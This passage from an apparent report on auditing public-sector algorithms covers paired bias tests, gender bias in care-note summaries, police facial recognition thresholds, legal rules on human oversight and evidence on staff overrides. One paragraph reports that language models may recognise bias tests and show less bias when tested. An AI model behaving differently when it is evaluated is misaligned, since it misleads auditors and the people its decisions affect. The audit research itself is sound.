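Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the result from one pair of applications is weak evidence. According to Gaebler and colleagues' *Supplemental Material*, the rating of the same application varied by about half a point between runs. If this is the standard deviation, the difference between the ratings of two versions has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points (0.5 × √2) from chance. The average difference over 801 pairs then has a standard error of 0.7 / √801, or about 0.025 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.1.

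A test with many comparisons also needs a correction for false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, a common correction, ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / m. Only the results up to that rank count as significant, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among them to about 5 percent.

The models gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. Hiring rates would have differed by a few percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. A later version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the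 cause may be developers' attempts to correct bias late in training.

*What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) is one of two studies that Gaebler and colleagues cite as reporting disparities in the opposite direction. A public body therefore can't rely on a test of the same model on a different task.

### What a change of name leaves out

A paired test detects only a system's response to the attribute the auditor changed. Amsterdam's Smart Check did not use an applicant's sex, so a paired test that changed only that attribute would have missed the bias against women that appeared in the pilot.

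Gaebler and colleagues found a similar limit when they removed names and pronouns from the real applications. The gaps between groups barely changed, and software could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what remained. Someone's previous jobs or way of speaking can reveal either.

An auditor could change several details of a job application together, for example by giving the female version a career break and part-time work. This is more realistic, but the two versions then differ in ways an employer might legitimately consider, so a different result could be due to qualifications rather than gender. Changing only the name avoids this problem but can produce applicants who are rare in real life. It is probably best to run both tests and report the results separately.

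The format of a test also affects its results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes tests in which language models allocated charitable aid, a task similar to a welfare office's. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. The disparities became several times larger when the researchers disguised the test, which suggests that the models may recognise tests for bias and show less bias in them. An auditor should therefore use the same format as officials and make the cases look like ordinary work.

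### Gender in summaries of care notes

Some UK councils use language models to summarise social workers' notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether summaries differ when only the person's gender changes. He started with assessments of older people's needs that social workers in one London borough had written between 2010 and 2020. He excluded notes that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those about a mastectomy, and all mentions of domestic violence. He also excluded texts over 500 words, which his computer could not process.

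Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to correct the spelling in each note and then to write a version for the other gender. He kept a pair only if both texts had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, apart from gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 from notes originally about women and 256 from notes originally about men.

Four models then summarised every text at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were both from 2024, while Meta's BART and Google's T5 were older models included for comparison. Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment, how often they used words related to four themes, and the frequency of individual words.

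He also tested the three programs he used to score sentiment. One gave the original notes different scores depending on gender, so he dropped it. Otherwise, he might have blamed the language models for a bias in the program. The other two barely agreed with each other (their correlation was 0.09), which makes the sentiment results hard to interpret, but both rated Gemma's summaries for men as more negative.

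The word counts are easier to understand because the notes for men and women contained the same words for each theme, so any gap arose in the summaries.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
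| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5 percent more words on physical health for men than for women, 8 percent more on mental health and 10 percent more on appearance. All three gaps remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Llama 3 showed no significant gap on any measure. BART used more subjective language for men, and BART and T5 each used a few individual words more often for one gender.

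Gemma also described men's needs more directly. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It often began women's summaries by describing the text instead of the person. In one pair of summaries, it wrote that the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

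Most of the gap comes from Gemma omitting illnesses from women's summaries rather than inventing them for men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary contained a diagnosis missing from the original.

The average differences are small, and any one of the striking pairs could be due to chance. The test on themes treats every word as independent, although the same note produced six summaries of each version, so its p-values may be too low. For individual words, Rickman required a second test that accounted for the source note, and many of Gemma's differences passed it. He found similar patterns in about 400 artificial notes.

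It would have been better to use a model outside the comparison to prepare the notes. Llama 3 rewrote them and then came out as the fairest. The checks on the pairs make a serious distortion unlikely but can't rule it out.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to harm in a single case. BART described women as "unwise" 12 times and men 5 times, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. But a social worker who reads that a woman makes unwise decisions about her care may treat her differently.

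Rickman did not test whether social workers who read these summaries would give women less care. That would take an experiment with staff, or a comparison of care decisions before and after a council introduced the tool.

### Police facial recognition

Testers cannot change a real face's ethnicity and nothing else, so they test facial recognition by comparing groups of people photographed under similar conditions. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, has run several of these tests for the police. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the first covered software used by the Metropolitan Police and by South Wales Police, which had lost a court case in 2020 partly because it had not properly checked its software for bias.

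The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the software that searches the Police National Database. Officers use the software after a crime to compare a picture, such as a security camera image, with custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million images.

The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteer's photograph was in the collection for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, in which any match was wrong.

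The software gives each match a similarity score and shows only matches that meet a threshold. The table shows the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the collection, and the share that returned at least one wrong person when the person searched for was not in it.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
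|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

A stricter threshold nearly eliminates wrong matches, but the software then misses more of the people it should find, at different rates for different groups. At a threshold of 0.90, it found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

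At 0.80, searches for Black women produced wrong matches about 99 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70 the ratio was below 5, although the gap had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57. The larger ratio also depends on very few errors, since the 0.1 percent rate for white women represents roughly one wrong match in what were probably about 800 searches. The high rate for Black women is much more reliable evidence than the ratio.

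NPL did not correct for multiple comparisons. With a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across its 12 main tests, the differences in wrong matches by ethnicity and age remain significant, as does the difference between Black women and Black men, but the overall difference between men and women (p = 0.025) does not.

A wrong match mainly harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture. NPL therefore estimated who would appear as the top match if searches followed the pattern of arrests. It concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the software. But its figures show that the software also matters a lot. Black women made up about 1 percent of the arrests NPL used, but 9 percent of the top matches at a threshold of 0.70. Their real share of top matches is probably lower, because the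 test collection contained as many Black women as white men.

The photographs in the test were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many from security cameras. NPL also did not examine how well officers catch the software's mistakes.

### What the police did with the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent.

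That fall is much larger than the test would suggest. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced the share of people correctly identified by only 8 percentage points. Either most of the lost matches were wrong, or real pictures are so much worse than the test photographs that many correct matches also score low. If most were wrong, the police gave up very little by raising the threshold. They could find out which explanation is right by checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcomes of the investigations.

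The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office has said that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches. If this figure comes from the same test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. At those settings, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database would return a wrong match. The Home Office described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

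The Home Office replied that a trained operator and an investigator check every match, and that police must find other evidence before they act. Police reissued the training and guidance. The Home Office bought different software, supplied by Idemia. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that NPL found settings at which this software was accurate, with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

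The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and that in a few cases officers relied on matches too heavily, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Earlier that month, the Home Office had announced an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

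A watchdog helps only if it sees test results promptly. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) shows that the UK's data protection regulator learned of the bias in the technology only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Deriving a test from human rights

A paired test can't reveal a fault that affects everyone equally, such as a benefits chatbot giving all claimants the wrong appeal deadline.

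Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, propose a three-stage evaluation that starts from the rights a system could harm. Evaluators first choose the tasks through which a model could affect a right in a particular setting. They then design measures of the harmful outputs. Finally, they interpret the results according to the severity of the harm, who suffers it, how likely it is and whether someone can remedy it. The possibility of remedy depends on the organisation using the model, so a test of the model alone cannot measure it.

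In their case study on political journalism, they had five models write about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They identified three possible failures for the right of access to information: repeating the claim without correcting it, leaving it out, or denying it without evidence. An evaluator who counted only false statements would see no harm in leaving out the claim.

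The same approach could work for a benefits chatbot. Suppose an evaluator asks it the same questions about refused claims in fluent and broken English, and checks whether it mentions the right to appeal. The chatbot fails to do so in 4 percent of its answers to the fluent questions and 10 percent of its answers to those in broken English. If 10,000 people a month ask these questions in broken English, the chatbot fails to tell 1,000 of them about their right to appeal. The paired comparison reveals the unequal treatment, but even the 4 percent failure rate may be unacceptable when the deadline to appeal is short.

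This method requires evaluators to explain why they are measuring something, which many fairness tests don't. But it does not determine how many failures are too many, and two evaluators could weigh the same results differently. Like an impact assessment, it needs limits that the deployer sets before the test.

### What outputs can reveal

Anyone who can send inputs to a system and see its outputs can run a paired test, even if the provider keeps the model secret. The test can often show that the system treats two groups differently, but not why. Testing the public version of a chatbot also may not show what happens in practice, because a council's version may have different instructions, documents and filters.

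NPL had the software and could vary the threshold, but outsiders who read its results still do not know which row of the table applies to a real search. The police could settle this by publishing the threshold they use, a single number that would reveal no trade secrets. For a language model, an auditor needs the exact version, the deployer's instructions and the settings that control randomness.

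Other questions require deeper access. The auditor needs the training data to find out whether a bias came from past decisions, and records of use to learn how often the tested situation occurs. The model's internal parameters are useful for investigating causes, but they don't show whether a social worker corrected the summary.

Rickman could get the models easily because their developers had published them. The care records were harder to work with because he could use them only in a secure environment with limited computing power. A council could help outside researchers by publishing artificial notes and running the researchers' tests on the real notes itself.

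### When the provider changes the model

A test result applies only to the version that the auditor tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated the same audit over 13 months on models that decided whether to invest in start-ups. The pitches differed only in the founder's name and university. Start-up investment is not a public service, but public bodies often buy models from the same kind of provider.

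Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, two had been retired by a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still had the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen to about four-fifths of its original size. The provider could have changed the filters or default settings, or replaced the model behind the name, and users would not have seen this in its answers.

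The preference appeared in all 16 rounds of testing, across old and new models, but its size varied. An old audit is therefore useful for deciding what to test next, but it is weak evidence that the current system is within a legal or agreed limit.

New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they could edit. In both cases that could be checked, they gave less notice than promised. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every answer and doing a new audit whenever anything changes. A public body could require both in its contract. It should also keep a fixed set of test cases and run them before accepting a new version and whenever it changes its own instructions to the model.

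A public body that runs a published model on its own computers can prevent unannounced changes, but it then has to decide when to update. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the version that NPL tested in 2025 dated from 2020, and the vendor had updated the software several times since.

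## Whether officials can and do override a system

Amsterdam, the DWP and the Home Office all defended their systems partly by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This defence works only if officials can disagree with the system and do so when it is wrong. Human involvement also matters legally, because the strictest European and UK rules on automated decisions stop applying once a person plays a meaningful part.

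### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, for example where national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A deployer cannot avoid the article by having someone sign whatever the computer produces, because European regulators require the human's part to be more than "a token gesture".

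In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended the article's reach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The same reasoning could apply when a city buys a fraud score and nearly always acts on it.

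The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the Court accepted the referring German court's account that a low score almost always led to a refusal. In a public body, somebody has to measure how often decisions follow the score.

Article 14 of the AI Act will apply to most high-risk public uses from December 2027. It requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An auditor has to check both, because staff in a benefits office may be afraid to use even a well-designed override.

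The UK has kept a similar test but changed its legal consequences. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Such decisions used to be banned with exceptions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that they have generally been allowed with safeguards since 5 February 2026. The deployer must inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. A UK benefits office whose staff rubber-stamp a system's refusals may therefore be acting lawfully, but it must still provide the safeguards because rubber-stamping doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

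### When involvement is meaningful

In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets out five criteria for human involvement in a decision. The person should review the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The criteria apply to every decision, so if an official spot-checks 5 percent of automated refusals, the other 95 percent are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

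The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is still draft guidance and will feed into a statutory code of practice. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), expects officials to look beyond the data the system used. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm rates as an underperformer for clocking in late. A human assessor might notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In a similar example, the ICO treats an HR manager's review of clocking-in data before issuing a lateness warning as meaningful involvement. But a manager who sees only that data would not know about a dentist's appointment. The Dutch approach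 is better for an audit because many of the errors a person could catch come from facts the system never had.

*Better decision-making with AI*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' final guidance from July 2025, warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect an official's decision.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), which advises the Dutch government on tax and benefits, places the official's review after the automated outcome and before its consequences. Selecting a tax return for an ordinary manual check usually has no significant effect on the taxpayer, so the official can review the return after it is selected. But if the system automatically stores the risk label or shares it with other agencies, the selection may already have had a significant effect before anyone looks at the file.

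The AP then asked the Dutch tax authority about its practice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) reports that the tax authority was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The tax authority said that people intervened in the process for over three-quarters of the tools and that nobody did for nearly 15 percent. It did not know about the rest. The AP told the tax authority to find out whether the intervention it had reported was meaningful, and asked for a plan by December 2025.

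### Eight things to check

An auditor can turn these standards into checks, each with its own evidence.

| What to check | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|
| Staff have the authority to depart from the output, and the software lets them | The written mandate, and a walk-through in which an official overrides a test case on screen |
| Staff can see the facts they need | Screenshots, a list of the records staff can open, and access logs that show whether they opened them |
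| Staff have enough time | Daily targets, and timestamps for each case |
| Staff understand how the system fails | Training materials, and interviews about its main inputs and common errors |
| Staff can disagree without being penalised | Appraisal rules, and interviews without managers present |
| An override reaches the final decision | A sample of overrides, each traced to the letter or payment the person received |
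| Someone can stop the system | The names of those who may do so, and a timed drill |
| The logs are complete | Raw log entries, compared with case files |

A walk-through can reveal problems that don't appear in a policy document. The AP describes a manager who sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never been told how to correct it. The auditor should also count the steps needed to agree or disagree with the system, including any written reasons or supervisor's approval.

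Screen layout may also influence officials. A red risk score can suggest that someone has committed fraud, and a list sorted by town may lead staff to investigate more people from Amsterdam than from Zoetermeer. A precise number can also make officials doubt themselves. In another of the AP's examples, an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership hesitates because the algorithm has given the applicant a 9.

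An auditor can first check whether officials have enough time to review each case. An official who works seven hours and must clear 60 flags has seven minutes for each. If reading the bank statements takes ten minutes, the official cannot review every case properly and meet the target. The auditor can then use timestamps to estimate how long officials spent on each case, though a case left open over lunch will appear to have had a long review. Confirming a flag without opening the documents is stronger evidence that an official did not review the case properly.

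In interviews, the auditor should ask what happens after each kind of mistake. If an official is held accountable for wrongly cancelling a flag but never for wrongly confirming one, confirming is the safe choice for that official.

The most direct test is to give staff cases with known errors. The AP calls this mystery shopping and suggests repeating it regularly. Some errors it mentions would make good test cases, such as a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary amount into a suspicious one, or an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. The auditor should also include correct flags, since otherwise an official who rejected every flag would get a perfect score. The people in the test cases must be fictitious, so that no real claimant loses money.

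Testing with more planted errors gives a more precise estimate of how often staff catch them. If staff catch 15 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 17 to 43 percent. If they catch 60 of 200, the interval narrows to about 24 to 36 percent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and staff who know about the test will probably take more care than usual. The AP warns that monitoring can discourage staff from questioning the algorithm, so reporting results by team rather than by individual is wise.

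An official may clear a taxpayer one year, but the same rule may select that person again the next. The AP gives the example of chronically ill people with low incomes and large deductions for care, whom a set of rules might select repeatedly. Tracing overrides should therefore include later selections and any copies of the flag that other agencies received.

In a stop drill, the auditor measures how long officials keep acting on the system's scores after the order to stop. Turning off the model may take a minute, but hundreds of flags could already be waiting in staff inboxes, and someone must have the authority to withdraw them.

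The log should record the score and version the official saw, when they saw it, what they decided and why, and the final outcome. It should also record changes to the inputs, because an official who fills in the questionnaire behind a score can often change the result by changing an answer, and an override count will not include this.

### What an override rate leaves out

The AP suggests counting overrides as a starting point for further investigation. The count is easy to obtain but provides very little information on its own.

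Suppose a system produces 1,000 flags, of which 300 are wrong. Staff in Office A reverse 120 flags, 90 of them wrong. They catch 30 percent of the errors (90 of 300) and reverse 4.3 percent of the correct flags (30 of 700). The log shows only a 12 percent override rate. Two other offices could have the same log but catch different shares of the errors.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
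| Flags reversed | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Wrong flags reversed | 90 | 36 | 120 |
| Sound flags reversed | 30 | 84 | 0 |
| Share of errors caught | 30% | 12% | 40% |
| Share of sound flags reversed | 4.3% | 12% | 0% |
| Share of remaining flags that are wrong | 23.9% | 30% | 20.5% |

Staff in Office B were no better than random selection at choosing which flags to reverse. Their reversals did not change the error rate, and 84 people who should have been investigated were not. Office C never reversed a correct flag, but it left 180 wrong ones in place.

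To tell the offices apart, the auditor needs independent reviewers to decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the score or the first official's decision. The sample must include flags that officials confirmed, because reviewing only the overrides in Office A would show that three-quarters of them were right but would not reveal the 210 errors that staff missed.

For Office A, the reviewers could examine all 120 overrides and a random 300 of the 880 confirmed flags. If they found 72 of the 300 (24 percent) to be wrong, the auditor would estimate that about 211 of the 880 were wrong. Adding the 90 errors that staff caught gives a total of about 301, so staff caught roughly 30 percent of the errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 27 to 34 percent. Reviewers can be wrong too, so two of them should judge some of the same cases independently to show how often they disagree.

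Staff cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so the share of errors they correct is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. If staff change 1 percent of outputs and 10 percent are wrong, they correct at most a tenth of the errors. A very low override rate therefore means that most errors go uncorrected, unless the system is extremely accurate.

The override rate is harder to define when staff do not see the system's output, as with the blinded referrals in DWP's advances model. The nearest equivalent to an override there is staff approving a request that the model flagged.

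### Job centres in Poland

Poland's job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the tool as advising caseworkers. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the system gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and assigned the groups automatically.

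Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. Its 2015 report, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, found that staff changed the profile the system assigned in 0.58 percent of cases. If one profile in ten was wrong, staff corrected at most 6 percent of the errors.

These errors could have serious consequences. Niklas, a legal researcher who worked on the report, says about 2 percent of people were in the first group, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the third group was formally excluded from most employment programmes, and nobody could appeal against their profile. The caseworker was therefore the main protection against a mistake.

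Caseworkers had reasons not to correct the profiles. The AP notes that, according to their handbook, the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The local offices did not report directly to the ministry, so an auditor who relied on an organisation chart would probably have missed this pressure. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same tool, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the conditions in which they work.

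The government eventually withdrew the tool after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that it violated data protection standards.

### Police and prisons in Spain

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection she gets. Officers could raise the automatic level but not lower it. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, found that they kept it in about 95 percent of cases.

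This one-way override makes sense if underestimating the danger is much worse than overestimating it. But staff cannot correct even the system's obvious overestimates, which use up police time that other women may need. An auditor should compare the share of risk levels that officers raised, roughly 5 percent, with the share that were too low.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. Those ratings may have been reasonable when officers accepted them, because most women receive low ratings and some of them would be killed even under a good system. But each file can show whether the officer knew of a warning sign that the questionnaire left out, and why the risk level was not raised in response.

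Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent offence. Staff consider its results in decisions on leave and parole. The Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff had departed from the algorithm's result in 3.2 percent of cases. If the tool was wrong in 10 percent of cases, staff could have corrected at most about a third of its errors.

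The low override rates for VioGén and RisCanvi may make staff look more passive than they were. In both systems, people who know the case enter the information used to calculate the score, so they can use their judgment before the score appears. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may answer a doubtful question in the way that raises her risk score. An auditor could test this by having a second officer fill in the questionnaire from the same evidence. Large differences between the two officers' answers would mean that much of the human influence is never recorded as an override.

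### Child welfare calls in Allegheny County

The strongest field evidence that staff can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, workers on its child welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. The score predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of placement is 18 or higher, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

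For some time, a technical fault made database queries wrongly return zeros for some inputs, so the screen showed incorrect scores. The county disclosed the fault. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. They analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

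Workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after its introduction, but chose different ones. Among calls where the recalculated score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Staff also often overrode the screen. They investigated 66 percent of the cases it labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34 percent. When the fault had caused the label, they were less likely to follow it and investigated 57 percent, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree. They still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, though some of those families may have needed an investigation for reasons the score did not cover.

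Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of the cases where the correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests the hotline staff had recognised a real need. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest range.

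This finding has two weaknesses. The correct score is only a prediction, so a worker who disagreed with it may have been right about the child. Some recalculated inputs differed because the records had changed since the call, for example when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to that change, the recalculated score would make the decision to investigate look better than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably had less effect than the zeros.

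The study also examined whether workers followed the tool differently for different families. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated more of the calls for which an investigation should have been mandatory. This was true for both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. The investigation rates did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, two features of the Allegheny process probably helped staff catch errors. Workers could hear the caller's account and open the records behind the score, which often contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers had only past records, so they could not determine how much each feature mattered. Laboratory and randomised studies are better suited to that question. The researchers also ask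 whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. An auditor could check by comparing new and experienced workers' decisions.

Other agencies can use the same method if they keep the score each official saw and the data behind it. Whenever they discover a fault, they can recalculate the old scores and check how often staff had noticed the errors, without having to plant any.

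## Experiments on people who supervise algorithms

The Allegheny County records show what hotline workers did after they saw a risk score, but not what the same workers would have done without it. In an experiment, researchers can find this out by choosing at random who sees the advice, or which advice they see.

Experimenters look for two opposite failures: accepting an algorithm's bad advice (automation bias) and rejecting its good advice (algorithm aversion). Correcting one can cause the other, because if an agency tells its staff to be more sceptical and they can't tell good advice from bad, they will reject more of both.

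### Laboratory tests of human monitors

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people to predict the risk that criminal defendants posed before trial. Some saw an algorithm's risk assessment, and a control group did not. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, though its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

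Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) studied people who monitored automated recommendations and could intervene. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that these monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, which is worse than intervening at random. For example, if 200 of 1,000 recommendations were badly wrong, monitors who changed 100 at random would change about 20 of the bad ones, while monitors with this tendency might change only 10. Overall, having a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate.

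### Professionals who hire and lend

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The team first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants solved as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The team used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used applicants' gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI did not have these two inputs.

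Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The team randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic one. Professionals earned more if an applicant they chose did well. The team told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly ignored the advice. They followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The table, based on the team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), compares the professionals' results with what they would have achieved by always following the AI.

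| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid on a loan of 100, actual choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid, always following the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the person hired, actual choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved, always following the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points and solved 61 sums, so the professionals' choices were about as good as random ones. The table probably overstates the AI's performance, because the AI rated the same applicants whose results it had learned from. Even so, the fair hiring model's picks were no better than the average applicant, and ignoring it barely worsened the professionals' results.

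The advice did affect whom they chose. Without AI, professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over a similar man about 54 percent of the time. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, the conference paper reports discrimination against women, while the results section of the longer report describes only a smaller disadvantage for men. The switch to favouring men is clearest among male professionals. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. Bias in advice can evidently affect people's decisions even when they follow the advice too rarely to benefit from it.

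The professionals rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one, although the team had told them which one they had. How much they said they relied on the AI also had no significant relation to how often they followed it. An auditor who asks officials whether they rely on a score should therefore check the answers against the logs.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

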